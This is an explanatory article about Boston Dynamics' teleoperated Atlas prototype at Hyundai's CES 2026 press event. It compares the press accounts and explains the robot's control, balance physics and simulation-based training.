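# The live Atlas demonstration at CES 2026 and what it showed

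## What is Atlas, and who makes it?

Atlas is a humanoid robot that the American company Boston Dynamics is developing for factory work. Since 2013 the company has given the name to several quite different machines. On 5 January 2026 it showed one of them to a live audience in a Las Vegas hotel ballroom, at a press event that its owner, the South Korean carmaker Hyundai, held before the CES trade show. The robot got up from the floor, walked around for several minutes and waved, while an engineer piloted it from nearby, according to WBUR's *Hyundai and Boston Dynamics unveil humanoid robot Atlas at CES* (2026), an Associated Press report. Until then, most people had seen Atlas only in videos that the company had filmed and edited itself.

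### Boston Dynamics and its owners

Marc Raibert founded Boston Dynamics in 1992 as an offshoot of the Leg Laboratory, his research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which studied machines that balance and move on legs. For its first two decades the company relied largely on research contracts, many of them from the US military. One military contract produced BigDog, a four-legged machine meant to carry loads for soldiers. The company had little to sell until June 2020, when it put Spot, a robot about the size and shape of a dog, on general sale. Stretch, a wheeled machine with a single arm that unloads boxes from trucks, came later. In 2025, Atlas was not yet on the market. The company deployed more than 500 robots that year and took in around $130 million from Spot and Stretch, Crowe (2026) reported in *Boston Dynamics, Google reunite on next-gen Atlas humanoid*.

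Google bought Boston Dynamics in December 2013. *Google Buys Boston Dynamics, Gets a Bunch of Scary Robots* (Chang, 2013) describes how Andy Rubin, the former head of Google's Android phone software, revealed the purchase in a tweet two weeks after news of his new robotics venture. Rubin soon left, and former employees later told Reuters that the team had struggled to find a place inside Google without him, according to Fortune's *SoftBank Will Buy 2 Robotics Businesses From Google Parent Alphabet* (2017). The same article reports that SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, agreed in June 2017 to buy Boston Dynamics and Schaft, a Tokyo maker of walking robots. Arnis Mangolds, a robotics expert who had worked with Boston Dynamics, told Reuters that Boston Dynamics was probably the leader in its field in the United States, but that its technology was "not ready for prime time" and few owners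 had the patience for that.

SoftBank controlled Boston Dynamics for about four years. In December 2020 it announced that it would sell control to Hyundai Motor Group (SoftBank, 2020), and on 21 June 2021 the two companies jointly announced that the sale was complete (SoftBank, 2021). News reports use both dates for the sale. The deal valued Boston Dynamics at $1.1 billion. Hyundai took 80%, worth the $880 million that Crowe gives as the price, and SoftBank kept the rest.

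"Hyundai" here means a group of companies, not only the car brand. Nam (2026), in *Hyundai Motor Group to take full ownership of Boston Dynamics*, listed Boston Dynamics' shareholders as of July 2026. An investment firm jointly owned by Hyundai Motor, Kia and the parts maker Hyundai Mobis held 56.3%. The logistics company Hyundai Glovis held 11.25%, and the group's executive chair, Chung Euisun, personally held 22.5%. Further investment by Hyundai had diluted SoftBank's stake to 9.65%, and SoftBank had just used a contractual right to sell that stake to Hyundai. The group said at the time that it was reviewing the purchase under its internal procedures.

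The three owners wanted different things from Boston Dynamics. *波士顿动力任命AI老将罗希特·普拉萨德为新任CEO，加速Physical AI商业化* (2026), an article by the journalist Yi Yuqin on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), compares the company under Google to a top research laboratory. SoftBank began to push for sales, and Hyundai set the narrower goal of getting robots working on real production lines. Yi puts the company's losses from 2021 to 2025 at about 8.5 billion yuan (roughly $1.2 billion), so Hyundai had reason to want a humanoid that it could use and sell.

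Robert Playter, who had worked at Boston Dynamics since the 1990s, was its chief executive at the time of the stage demonstration and stepped down the following month. KSL's *Boston Dynamics appoints ex-Amazon executive Rohit Prasad as CEO* reports that Prasad took over on 7 October 2026.

### Three robots with one name

News reports often say "Atlas" without saying which one. The differences matter here, because a backflip by one machine is poor evidence about another.

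| | Hydraulic Atlas | Prototype Atlas | Product Atlas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 2013 to 2024 | From April 2024 | From January 2026 |
| What moves the joints | Fluid under pressure | Electric motors | Electric motors |
| Purpose | Research, at first for search and rescue | Research towards a factory robot | Sale to industry |
| On stage, 5 January 2026 | Absent | Walked and waved | Stood still, as a model |

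The hydraulic Atlas worked on the same principle as an excavator's arm, with a pump forcing fluid into cylinders that pushed the limbs. Boston Dynamics developed it at the request of DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, which was interested in humanoids for search and rescue, according to Freethink's *Boston Dynamics retires dancing Atlas robot — and debuts its electric replacement*. The 2013 version drew its power through a cable. A smaller version, introduced in 2016, carried its own battery and stood about 1.5 metres tall. These robots ran obstacle courses, danced and turned somersaults in the company's best-known videos.

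Boston Dynamics retired the hydraulic Atlas on 16 April 2024 and presented an electric version the next day. In its history of the robot, Boston Dynamics (2026) explains that electric motors made Atlas simpler, quieter and more energy-efficient, and that the company wanted a humanoid customers could run and maintain themselves. The company kept the human shape because factories and their tools suit human bodies, but it wrote in its April 2024 announcement that the robot would move in whatever way did the job most efficiently, even if no person could move like that.

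That electric robot is the prototype Atlas, which Hyundai Motor Group (2026) describes in its CES exhibition guide as an early-stage model for testing the core abilities that later products would need. The product Atlas is a redesign for mass production. The engineers cut the number of different parts, for instance by using three basic types of actuator, the motorised units that move the joints, throughout the robot. The product version can also lift up to 50 kilograms, while Hyundai gives the prototype's limit as a little over 32.

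The prototype walked on stage, not the product version. Crowe states this outright, and the Associated Press reports that the prototype ended its turn by swinging its arms towards a motionless blue model of the product version. The audience never saw the product Atlas walk. This is easy to miss because the company showed one robot and launched the other at the same event, and headlines focused on the launch. TechRadar's *Boston Dynamics' Atlas humanoid robot is now a product* (2026) is typical in reporting the new product and the first public demonstration side by side. Visitors to Hyundai's exhibition that week could then see all three kinds of Atlas, because the company had also brought a hydraulic Atlas from 2016 out of the archive.

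Zachary Jackowski, who runs the Atlas programme at Boston Dynamics, introduced the robot on stage as appearing "for the first time ever in public". That was true of the electric Atlas, but outside teams had operated hydraulic robots also named Atlas in DARPA's public robot contests about ten years earlier.

### Who or what controls the robot

People who argue about what a robot demonstration proves use a few technical terms, most of which describe how the work is divided between a person and the robot's software.

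Degrees of freedom are the independent ways in which a machine's joints can move. A door has one, because it can only swing on its hinges. The product version of Atlas has 56, according to the launch press release (Boston Dynamics, 2026). A high number lets a robot reach and twist in many ways but also makes it hard to control. A walking robot has to correct its joints many times a second to stay upright. No human operator could set several dozen joints by hand at that speed, so software must handle some of the control even when a person is in charge.

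Teleoperation means that a person controls the robot from a distance, as a child drives a toy car with a handset. The word covers a wide range of arrangements:

- At the lightest, the operator pushes a stick or taps a screen to make the robot walk forward or turn. The software works out where to put each foot and how to keep the balance.
- The operator may also pick a ready-made movement from a menu, such as a wave, which the robot then carries out from start to finish.
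- With closer control, the operator moves one of the robot's hands to a chosen spot, and the software bends the elbow, shoulder and waist to suit.
- At the most detailed, the operator wears a virtual-reality headset and moves both arms, and the robot's arms copy the movement as it happens.

An operator using a tablet decides where the robot goes and perhaps when it waves. An operator wearing a headset also supplies much of the skill in a task such as folding a shirt, because the robot's hands follow the operator's.

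Boston Dynamics uses "teleoperated" in a narrower sense. Its press release lists three ways to control the product Atlas: autonomous, teleoperated, and by a tablet "steering interface". Crowe adds that the teleoperated mode uses a headset. The company therefore treats tablet steering as separate from teleoperation, although a person directs the robot from a distance in both cases. The broader sense, which covers both, is more useful for judging a demonstration, as long as one also asks how detailed the control was. Readers can't tell that from a report that an engineer "piloted" Atlas or that the show was "teleoperated".

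An autonomous robot chooses its own actions based on what its sensors detect, without a person steering it. A robot vacuum cleaner does this when it finds its way around a chair. People still decide what the job is and when it starts. Atlas operated autonomously when it sorted parts at Hyundai's stand later in the week (the booth demonstration). Jackowski told the stage audience that Atlas would move around on its own in actual use, and that the pilot was there only for the show.

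In robotics, a policy is a learned program that turns sensor readings, such as joint angles and camera images, into motor commands many times a second. Engineers train the policy rather than writing each response by hand. They either let it practise in a computer simulation or give it recorded examples to imitate. Boston Dynamics used both methods in 2025, and collected the examples by having people control the robot remotely as it did the task.

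Teleoperation can also be used to train robots to act autonomously. Carolina Parada, who heads robotics at Google DeepMind, the artificial-intelligence laboratory that became a partner in the Atlas project at CES, told Crowe that a robot can learn nearly anything people can demonstrate consistently by teleoperation, as long as it has the sensors the task requires. A robot with a human pilot can also depend heavily on machine learning. For example, the operator may only command "forward" while a learned policy moves the legs.

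Manipulation means grasping, moving and placing objects, such as taking a mug out of the dishwasher and setting it on a shelf. It is a separate skill from walking, so a robot that walks well may still fumble a mug that is slippery, half hidden behind a plate or facing the wrong way. Hyundai's first use for Atlas is parts sequencing, which is mostly manipulation. The robot picks car components from one shelf and sorts them onto another in the order the assembly line needs them. Crowe's account of the stage demonstration says that Atlas stood, walked, waved, spun and bent, but doesn't mention it handling objects.

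### A carmaker at an electronics show

CES, originally the Consumer Electronics Show, is a trade show held in Las Vegas every January. Large exhibitors hold press events just before the halls open, and the carmaker Hyundai held its event the day before. Much of it was about robots. Spot robots danced to a K-pop song at the start, and Atlas followed. The companies also announced the partnership with Google DeepMind, which meant Google was again working with a robot maker it had once owned.

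In the 2021 joint release on its purchase of Boston Dynamics, Hyundai said it wanted to become a "Smart Mobility Solution Provider" and would build a robotics business covering everything from components to logistics. By January 2026, the group's member companies were involved in nearly every stage of that plan. Hyundai Mobis was to supply the actuators for Atlas, and the group's car factories were to be the first large customer, with the robots sorting parts at a plant in Georgia from 2028. Boston Dynamics had already said in April 2024 that it would test the electric Atlas at Hyundai. The group chose the theme "Partnering Human Progress" for its CES exhibition, which it presented as part of a new strategy for AI robots.

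Hyundai also had a financial interest in how well Atlas came across. Nam reports that by July 2026 securities firms were valuing Boston Dynamics at up to 100 trillion won, about $67 billion at the article's exchange rate and about sixty times its 2021 valuation. People in the industry expected the group to list the company on a stock exchange eventually, though Hyundai said it had decided nothing. Hyundai thus hosted the stage demonstration as the robot's owner, a supplier of its parts and its first big customer, and nobody independent of Hyundai and Boston Dynamics chose the robot's task.

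## What happened on the stage on 5 January 2026?

Atlas was one item in a presentation that Hyundai Motor Group had announced in advance for 1:00 to 1:45 p.m. local time at the Mandalay Bay Convention Center in Las Vegas, with a live stream on YouTube. Photographs that Hyundai Motor Group (2026) published afterwards show nine executives and engineers from Hyundai, Boston Dynamics and Google DeepMind at the event. They also had factory plans, a training centre and an AI partnership to announce. Reporters described what Atlas did in some detail, but none timed the individual movements, so the order of events is better established than their length.

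### From the opening dance to the blue robot

A group of Spot robots danced in step before the announcements, according to Creative Collaboration's *CES 2026* (2026), a repost of a report by the technology site Mashable. Marc Raibert, who now runs a separate robotics institute funded by Hyundai, had come to watch. Crowe took this as a sign of how much the event mattered, because Raibert doesn't usually appear at CES.

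Jackowski then welcomed Atlas, which got up from the floor as he spoke. Lance Ulanoff describes this moment most closely in TechRadar's *CES 2026 robots were wild, silly, and sometimes disappointing* (2026). Atlas lay flat, in a position that Ulanoff thought he would have struggled to get up from. It turned its joints and body in ways no human could, stood up without apparent effort and stepped forward. Mashable's reporter found the same movement awkward. Boston Dynamics said this was the best way for Atlas to get up, since a robot doesn't have to do it the way people do.

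Once upright, the robot walked about the stage, sometimes waving to the crowd and swiveling its head "like an owl", according to an Associated Press report carried by WBUR. Crowe wrote that Atlas stood, walked, waved, spun, bent, waved again and left, in that order. Ulanoff also saw it dance and strike poses that reminded him of a bodybuilding contest. Crowe, who has covered robotics for years, called the demonstration "low-key".

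According to Mashable, Boston Dynamics announced the product version and described its capabilities while the audience watched the prototype walk. The product version could reach 7.5 feet (2.3 metres), work in temperatures from −4 to 104 degrees Fahrenheit (−20 to 40 degrees Celsius) and change its own battery. The performance ended with the prototype gesturing towards the motionless blue model.

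### Where the accounts differ

Four reports describe the performance in enough detail to compare.

| Report | Movements | Time active | Control | Product version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WBUR (Associated Press) | Rose, walked, waved, swiveled its head, swung its arms | "Several minutes" | Engineer piloting from nearby | Static; the prototype gestured to it at the end |
| Crowe | Stood, walked, waved, spun, bent, waved, left | Not given | "Teleoperated" | Behind a curtain until "later" |
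| TechRadar | Rose from lying flat, stepped forward, waved, danced, posed | Not given | Not given | Hard to tell apart from the prototype in the text |
| Mashable | Rose, walked | Not given | Not given | Announced as the prototype walked |

One Associated Press report is the only source for how long Atlas was active, which it gives as "several minutes". The phrase turns up in many places because news organisations republish the agency's articles. For example, the same sentences appeared under NBC News's name in a thread on Slashdot, a discussion site for technology news.

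It also isn't clear that Atlas walked the whole time. Mashable reported that it walked during at least part of the announcement, but an anonymous Slashdot commenter complained that it just stood there while the presenters played videos and gave speeches. The comment is weak evidence, but it is still safer to say that Atlas was on its feet for several minutes than that it walked continuously for that long.

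Crowe and the Associated Press disagree about the ending. Crowe writes that Atlas left and the product version later appeared from behind a curtain. The Associated Press reports that the prototype presented the blue product version. A Hyundai photograph in Crowe's article supports the Associated Press account, since it shows the two robots on stage together and, according to the caption, the prototype helped unveil the product version. Atlas may have left and come back, or Crowe may have compressed the sequence. If Atlas came back, the audience saw two shorter appearances rather than a continuous one, and the engineers could have checked the robot in between.

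Ulanoff's "dances" are probably the spins and bends that Crowe lists, since nobody else mentions Atlas dancing. None of the four reports mentions a jump or a backflip.

Both companies confirmed that the prototype had performed, Boston Dynamics (2026) in its press release and Hyundai Motor Group (2026) in its summary of the show ten days later. Some of the confusion comes from Hyundai's advance notice, in which the company promised to bring "the new Atlas robot" onto the stage, a description that fits either machine. Ulanoff goes from the "new production model on display" to the robot that got up off the floor without distinguishing between them. *Isn't That Just a Human?*, a round-up of foreign coverage in The Asia Business Daily (2026), quotes the broadcaster Euronews as concluding that Atlas had "proven it is no longer just a prototype", although the robot that gave the demonstration was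 a prototype.

In the same round-up, the Korean newspaper overstated the Associated Press's praise. The agency had written that the demonstration "appeared flawless", which was one observer's impression from the room. In its English version, the newspaper wrote that the agency had judged the demonstration "outstanding, without any mistakes or shortcomings", leaving out the hedge "appeared". Translation may explain part of the change.

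### The engineer at the controls

According to the Associated Press, an engineer nearby controlled Atlas remotely throughout the performance. The agency attributes this to Jackowski, so it is the company's own account.

The article paraphrases Jackowski on this point and doesn't specify whether he was speaking from the stage or to reporters, so people in the ballroom may not have known about the pilot while they watched. Neither the Associated Press nor Crowe names the engineer or describes the controls, so it is unclear how much of the movement the engineer chose and how much the software determined.

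Many readers would not have known that an engineer was controlling Atlas remotely. Boston Dynamics did not mention it in its press release. The Asia Business Daily's round-up repeats the agency's description of the walking, the waving and the owl-like head, but leaves out the engineer. Ulanoff's article also omits the remote control, which is odder because it bothered him in other robots at the trade show. He wrote that a small humanoid called Zeroth M1 appeared to be teleoperated, "like so many of them", and that another robot gave no sign it could do much without someone controlling it in the background. Yet he ranked Atlas above nearly everything else there.

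Jackowski said Atlas would move around on its own in real use, but nothing on stage could confirm this. Some evidence came the next day, when Atlas carried out a production task autonomously at Hyundai's exhibition stand, according to a first-hand report in The Investor (2026).

### What the audience did not see live

Hyundai's presentation mixed live movement, film and announcements, and it is easy to come away with the impression of having seen more than the robot did. Several things were missing from the live part:

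- Atlas did not handle any objects. None of the four reports has it picking up, carrying or placing anything, and a Slashdot reader who admired its balance was disappointed for this reason.
- It did not change its battery. The same reader had seen the battery swap on video and wished that the company had done it live.
- It did no factory work. Another reader objected that the presenters illustrated industrial uses with computer-generated scenes instead of footage from a real factory.
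- The product version did not move.

The comments about the films come from people who watched the recording, so they are weaker evidence than a reporter's account, but they are consistent with what the reporters wrote. TechRadar's news article on the launch describes the battery swap and the lifting strength "according to a release", the wording a journalist uses for something the company has said but nobody in the room has seen.

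The computer-generated scenes are puzzling, since real footage of Atlas in a factory already existed. CBS News' *Boston Dynamics' AI-powered humanoid robot is learning to work in a factory* describes how Boston Dynamics invited the American television programme *60 Minutes* to watch the robot learn to work at a Hyundai plant. The programme broadcast its segment on 4 January, the evening before the stage demonstration, according to Robotics 24/7's *CES 2026* (2026). The complaint is therefore fair about what the presenters chose to show, but it isn't evidence that Atlas had never been inside a factory.

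Most of the product version's advertised abilities also went untested. Hyundai says that the robot can learn most tasks in under a day. Boston Dynamics says that it can detect people nearby and work without a safety fence, and that once one robot has learned a task, every other robot in the fleet can do it too. A demonstration of a few minutes couldn't test these claims or the four-hour battery life, and the robot demonstrated was a different model. Press coverage still included untested features. The Asia Business Daily reports that The Guardian's article on robots at the trade show singled out the waterproofing and the automatic battery replacement.

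What the blue figure was is also uncertain. The Associated Press calls it a "static model", which could mean a finished robot standing still or a display piece that could not move. RobotShop's *CES 2026 Robotics Highlight* (2026), an article by a company that sells robots, reports that Jackowski told the audience production had "already started" in Boston. That makes it plausible that the figure was a working robot but doesn't establish it.

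### "For the first time ever in public"

Jackowski's introduction was broader than the claim his employer's owner had prepared, because he said only "Atlas" and left out "next-generation". Before the event, Asia News Network's *South Korea brings AI into the physical world at CES 2026* had announced the first public live demonstration of the "next-generation" Atlas, a fully electric machine. That narrower claim is accurate.

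Ulanoff could compare the new Atlas with older ones, because he had watched hydraulic versions at one of DARPA's robotics contests more than a decade earlier. He remembered huge, heavy machines that struggled to climb over obstacles or open a door. A Boston Dynamics executive he met at CES 2026 said the old robot "couldn't do anything."

The claim is more defensible if it refers only to shows that Boston Dynamics put on itself. TechRadar's news article says that until that Monday, the company had guarded the electric prototype closely and released only carefully edited videos. The *60 Minutes* crew had seen the robot in person, but they were invited visitors rather than a public audience, and viewers at home watched an edited programme. The ballroom audience watched the robot directly, so the company could not have edited out a fall.

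Even the electric Atlas had more than one public "first". The Investor described the task at Hyundai's stand on 6 January as the first time Atlas had done autonomous production work live in public. Hyundai described a half-time show at a football World Cup match in summer 2026 as the "first public demonstration" of how the product version moves, in a release carried by the Australian news agency AAP.

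## How did Atlas move, and how much did the operator do?

The press reports don't describe the engineer's controls, but Boston Dynamics' technical accounts of the robot make it very likely that the engineer chose what Atlas did and when, while software worked out how to move each joint and kept the robot upright. The engineer can't have acted out every movement for the robot to copy, because Atlas turned its head in a full circle, which no person can do.

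### From a command to a step

Suppose an operator pushes a stick forward to make the robot walk. The command contains a direction and perhaps a speed, and nothing about knees or ankles. Sleiman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ZEST*, describe how software can supply the rest on the prototype Atlas. The paper is joint work by Boston Dynamics and the RAI Institute, the robotics institute that Marc Raibert runs. With an operator's command added at the start, the process looks like this:

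1. The operator sends a command, such as "walk forward".
2. Software turns the command into a target movement, which roboticists call a reference. It gives the angle each joint should have at the next moment, as well as the height, speed and tilt of the body.
3. The policy takes in the reference and the latest sensor readings: the angle and speed of every joint, how fast the torso is rotating, and which way is down. It also takes in its own previous output. From all this it calculates a small correction for each joint.
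4. The software adds the correction to the reference angle and sends the sum to the joint as its target.
5. A simple controller at each joint drives the motor towards the target. It works like a spring with a damper, pulling harder the further the joint is from its target and slowing it down before it overshoots.
6. The sensors measure what happened, and steps 2 to 5 start again.

At the paper's settings, the policy calculates new targets 50 times a second. If the reference puts the knee at 40 degrees but the robot is tipping forward, the policy might add 3 degrees, for a target of 43. The researchers allow larger corrections at the hips and knees than at the head and wrists, because the hips and knees need more help to follow the reference.

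Sleiman and colleagues tested everything except the operator's command. Each policy they ran on the real robot followed one prepared movement from beginning to end, such as an 8.5-second walk. A walk that someone can steer needs software that generates the reference movement as the robot moves. The paper cites an existing example, a two-legged robotic character built by Grandia and colleagues that performs on stage while an animation program generates its movements in real time.

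Boston Dynamics has also controlled Atlas for years without a learned policy, using a method called model predictive control. The company's *Picking Up Momentum* explains how the method works on the hydraulic Atlas. The controller uses a mathematical model of Atlas to predict how the robot would move over the next short period under different actions. It picks the actions that come closest to the desired movement, and soon repeats the calculation with fresh measurements. The model needs enough detail to predict the movement correctly, because a wrong prediction usually makes Atlas fall over, but it must be simple enough for the computer to finish the calculation in time.

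Both methods let the robot depart from its reference motion. An animation played back without corrections would fail, because a real foot never lands exactly where the animator put it. According to Boston Dynamics' *Flipping the Script with Atlas*, the controller on the hydraulic robot adjusted the forces, posture and timing of a prepared movement when a foot slipped or an obstacle was a different height than expected. So a recorded gesture can still involve constant live control.

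### Why software has to keep the balance

A simple calculation shows how little time the robot has to correct a lean. It treats all of the robot's mass as sitting at one point, at a height *h* of 1 metre, on a stiff rod that pivots at the middle of the foot. If the mass is a distance *x* to one side of the pivot, gravity accelerates it further to that side at (*g*/*h*)*x*, where *g* is 9.81 metres per second squared, so the acceleration increases as the robot leans further.

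If the mass starts at rest with a lean of *x*₀, the lean after *t* seconds is

*x*(*t*) = *x*₀ cosh(*t*/*T*), where *T* = √(*h*/*g*) ≈ 0.32 seconds.

The hyperbolic cosine, cosh, starts at 1 and soon grows almost exponentially. The same model also shows what it would take to stop the fall. The robot has to press on the ground far enough out on the side it is falling towards, and that distance is *x*₀e^(*t*/*T*), where e is about 2.718. Roboticists call this spot the capture point. For a starting lean of 2 centimetres, the numbers are:

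| Time | Lean | Distance from the pivot to the capture point |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 2 cm | 2 cm |
| 0.3 s | 3 cm | 5 cm |
| 0.6 s | 7 cm | 13 cm |
| 1 s | 23 cm | 46 cm |

If the robot starts to tip forward, it can still recover after 0.3 seconds by pressing down with the front of its foot. After 0.6 seconds it would have to press at the tip of its 26-centimetre foot, and after one second it would need to take a step of nearly half a metre. People take about a quarter of a second to react to something they see, and an engineer watching from nearby would first have to notice a lean of 2 centimetres. A policy running 50 times a second sends 15 sets of corrections in 0.3 seconds.

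The model leaves out some of the ways a real robot can recover. *Walking on Partial Footholds Including Line Contacts with the Humanoid Robot Atlas* (2016), for example, describes a hydraulic Atlas that walked on surfaces as narrow as a line or a point, regaining its balance by taking quick steps and swinging its upper body. The calculation explains why an engineer would leave balance to the robot's own controller, but it can't prove how Boston Dynamics ran this show.

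Atlas has to adjust its balance even to wave. Suppose one arm weighs 5 kilograms and its centre moves 40 centimetres to the side. On a robot of about 90 kilograms, this shifts the overall centre of mass by about 2 centimetres, the same as the starting lean in the table. The legs, hips and torso have to compensate while the arm is moving. Software that coordinates all the joints to do this is called whole-body control.

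Boston Dynamics made this coordination more detailed over time. For the hydraulic robot's dance and parkour videos, the controller's model included only the robot's total mass and how that mass resists turning. To make Atlas throw a bag of tools while jumping, the engineers had to add the motion of every joint and the momentum of every part of the body. They couldn't control the legs' jump and the arms' throw separately, because the swinging bag changes how the whole robot turns in the air.

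### How Atlas learns to walk

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. A policy controls a simulated robot, a program scores the result, and the training process adjusts the policy to raise its score. In February 2025, Boston Dynamics (2025) announced an agreement with the Robotics & AI Institute to build a shared reinforcement learning system for the electric Atlas.

Sleiman and colleagues note that policies scored only on whether the robot gets somewhere often exploit the scoring rules and move in unnatural or overly aggressive ways, unless engineers spend a lot of time refining the rules. They instead give the robot a human movement to imitate. A motion-capture system records a person walking, and software fits the recording to the robot's proportions. The policy then earns points for staying close to the adapted movement.

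*60 Minutes* showed a version of this process. According to The Robot Report, correspondent Bill Whitaker put on a motion-capture suit and did jumping jacks, walked and gestured. The engineers used the recording to train 4,000 virtual robots in six hours. Sleiman and colleagues worked at a similar scale, training 4,096 simulated robots for about ten hours per skill on a single graphics processor. Because the robots all practise at once, ten hours of computing produces thousands of hours of practice.

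The score in *ZEST* has three parts. The robot gets points for matching the reference, loses points for jerky movements or for straining its joints, and earns a small bonus for every moment that it keeps going. Each matching term has the form

exp(−¼ · error²/σ²),

where σ sets how much error the researchers tolerate. For the position of the body, σ is 40 centimetres. A perfect match earns 1 point, a body 40 centimetres out of place earns 0.78, and one 80 centimetres out earns 0.37. This leaves the policy some room to drift from the recorded path if that helps the robot stay on its feet. The training program cuts an attempt short when the robot strays too far or hits something too hard. It also starts more attempts from the parts of a movement that go wrong most often.

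The real Atlas then walked much like a person. It landed on its heel and rolled onto its toes, almost straightened its knees, and stopped without stomping. Its joint angles differed from the reference by about 3 degrees on average and about 28 degrees at most. The researchers attribute the natural gait to the quality of the human recordings, to joints that respond quickly without being too stiff, and to the penalties for sudden movements.

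This may be how Atlas learned the fluid walk that reporters saw on stage, but the walk alone can't confirm it. Sleiman and colleagues compared a learned policy with Boston Dynamics' older method, a model predictive controller, in simulation, giving both the same reference movements. The two were nearly equal at walking, with average joint errors of 3.2 degrees for the policy and 2.7 for the older method. The policy did better at jogging and at a cartwheel, and it could roll on all fours, which the older method failed to do. Atlas did nothing that demanding in the ballroom. A lifelike gait mostly reflects a good reference movement, and is weak evidence of which controller was following it or how much a person was steering.

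### From simulation to the real robot

A simulated robot never matches the real one exactly. The real floor may be more slippery than in the simulation, a motor may respond a little late, or a sensor may give noisy readings. As a result, a policy that walks perfectly in simulation may fall over in the laboratory. Engineers call this difference in performance the sim-to-real gap.

One remedy is to vary the simulation during training, so that the policy can't rely on a single set of conditions. Sleiman and colleagues changed the friction of the floor, made each part of the body up to 10 percent lighter or heavier, added noise to the sensor readings and pushed the simulated robot at random moments. They kept the variation moderate, because too much can make a policy overcautious or too aggressive. After training, they tested each policy in a second simulator that runs the same software as the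 robot, then used the policy on the real robot without further training. They report consistent success over repeated trials.

*Training a Humanoid Robot for Hard Work* (Rodriguez, Rozen-Levy and Kamidi) describes similar training for the product Atlas, which learned to squat, lift a small refrigerator and carry it to an engineer. The reference was a simple animation, and Atlas practised the task for millions of simulated hours with refrigerators of different weights and floors with different amounts of grip. The training covered loads of 50 to 70 pounds (23 to 32 kilograms), but the real robot also managed a loaded refrigerator of more than 100 pounds (45 kilograms). This is good evidence that the policy could cope with conditions outside its training, at least for this task.

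The three engineers describe the sim-to-real gap on the product Atlas as very small and credit this partly to its simple motors, which are easier to simulate accurately. They still test on the real robot and go back to adjust the training. In a more recent example, The Korea Times' *Boston Dynamics' Atlas robot pulls off 360-degree spinning jump on wheels* (2026) reports that an experimental Atlas with wheels instead of feet landed a full spinning jump on its first attempt after simulated training. The policy also used the robot's wheels to roll during a sideways dash, a strategy that pleasantly surprised controls engineer Andy Wu.

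All of these results come from people who build the robot, and two of the three concern later machines than the one on stage. *ZEST* is the closest match because it used the prototype. Its policies use no cameras and assume a flat floor that isn't slippery. A ballroom stage meets that assumption, so a walk across it would not have needed anything beyond what the paper describes. The same policies might work less well on gravel or an oily factory floor.

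### Getting up from the floor

Atlas's way of standing up looks so odd that people at first took it for a publicity stunt, according to heise online's *Boston Dynamics explains the peculiar getting-up of the humanoid Atlas robot*. The article summarises an explanation a Boston Dynamics engineer gave in a December 2025 video, a few weeks before the stage demonstration.

The engineer's main point is that a person can feel the floor and their own limbs with their whole body, while Atlas has only a few sensors for this. It could kick itself in the arm without feeling it. The robot therefore gets up in a fixed order that avoids such accidents:

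- Atlas first arranges its limbs so that none of them is in the way, and it curls its fingers into a fist to protect them.
- Lying on its front, it swings its feet up from behind and sets them down on either side of its upper body. The feet touch nothing on the way, so their sensors give clean readings once they are on the floor.
- It then shifts its weight over its feet as fast as it can and stands up. This keeps the uncertain phase short and also saves energy.

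If the readings look wrong while it is getting up, Atlas can stop and lie down again safely, so a failed attempt on stage might have looked like the robot settling back onto the floor rather than crashing. CBS News' *How Boston Dynamics upgraded the Atlas robot* describes Atlas picking itself up "using only its feet", which the engineer's explanation also helps explain. A person pushes off with their hands because their hips can't bend far enough to put their feet beside their ribs.

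According to heise online, a light humanoid such as the G1 from the Chinese company Unitree can use other methods that would be harder for a machine of almost 90 kilograms. The same method is the most likely explanation for the contortions that TechRadar's reporter watched in the ballroom. It is unclear whether a learned policy or a model predictive controller carried them out. *ZEST* doesn't settle the matter, because all the movements in it start and end with the robot standing.

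### Joints that turn all the way round

Once Atlas was standing, it moved in ways no person could. Tangermann (2026) writes in *The Way Boston Dynamics' New Robot Moves Is Skin-Crawlingly Unnatural* that the robot spun its hands like a drill, rotated its head and turned its entire torso around. This is more specific than the "spun" and "bent" in Crowe's report, and Tangermann's title conveys the unease some viewers felt.

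These movements depend on continuous-rotation joints, which can keep turning past a full circle. In many robots, a cable runs across each joint to carry power and signals to the next part of the limb. Turning the joint too far in one direction would wind up the cable and eventually tear it, so designers add a stop. Scott Kuindersma, who heads robotics research at Boston Dynamics, told CBS News that wires no longer cross Atlas's rotating parts. The product Atlas has the same feature, and reliability was as much a reason for it as freedom of movement, since Rodriguez and colleagues write that cables across joints are the main cause of hardware failures in actuators.

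The prototype could already rotate its torso this way before CES. In May 2025, Robotics and Automation News (2025) published a company statement that the electric Atlas's head and torso were capable of "unlimited rotation". In a factory, this would let Atlas pick up a part from one shelf and put it on another behind it by turning its torso halfway round, without moving its feet. CBS News watched it turn its torso like this to walk in the opposite direction. Turning on foot would take several steps, and Atlas could lose its balance on each one.

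Atlas swiveled its head at the audience. The head can turn all the way around because the team reused an actuator from elsewhere in the body and saw no reason to add a stop that would limit it, according to Taylor Frey-Baker, a mechanical engineer at Boston Dynamics. This ability therefore took little extra design work. The rotation also makes it easy for people nearby to tell where Atlas is looking.

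The designers treated human likeness as secondary. Aaron Yabroff, who works on the robot's industrial design at Boston Dynamics, says the team was aiming for "a humanoid capability" but not a humanoid form. On the product Atlas, for example, they set the upper and lower parts of each leg side by side, so that the knee can bend further without pinching anyone's fingers. Robert Playter similarly told the ballroom audience that there was "more to it than just copying nature."

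A robot can't learn such movements from recordings of people, because no person can perform them. Sleiman and colleagues use animation instead. An animator poses a digital model of the robot at a series of moments, a computer fills in the movement between them, and the policy learns to follow the result. In one of their tests, the real Atlas stood on its hands and rotated its back in a way a human spine would not allow. Someone has to prepare a reference like this in advance, which suggests how the engineer could have controlled the robot on stage.

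### What the engineer could have controlled

Boston Dynamics lists three control modes (autonomous, teleoperated and tablet steering) for the product version of Atlas. The company may have used a different setup for the prototype, but the list is still a reasonable guide to how that robot could have been controlled.

The headset system is the best documented, because the company uses it to record training examples. Boston Dynamics' *Large Behavior Models Atlas Find New Footing* describes an operator who wears a virtual-reality headset showing the view from the robot's cameras and holds a controller in each hand. Trackers on the operator's chest and feet record the movement of the rest of the body. Atlas's hands move the same distance as the operator's, and it steps when the operator steps.

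Even in this arrangement, the software handles balance. The operator's movements set targets for the robot's hands, torso and feet, and a model predictive controller moves the joints to reach them while keeping the robot upright and its limbs from colliding. If the operator stumbled, the robot would receive a bad target, but the controller would still handle its balance. Before the engineers added the foot trackers, Atlas could crouch and reach under the operator's control but could not take steps.

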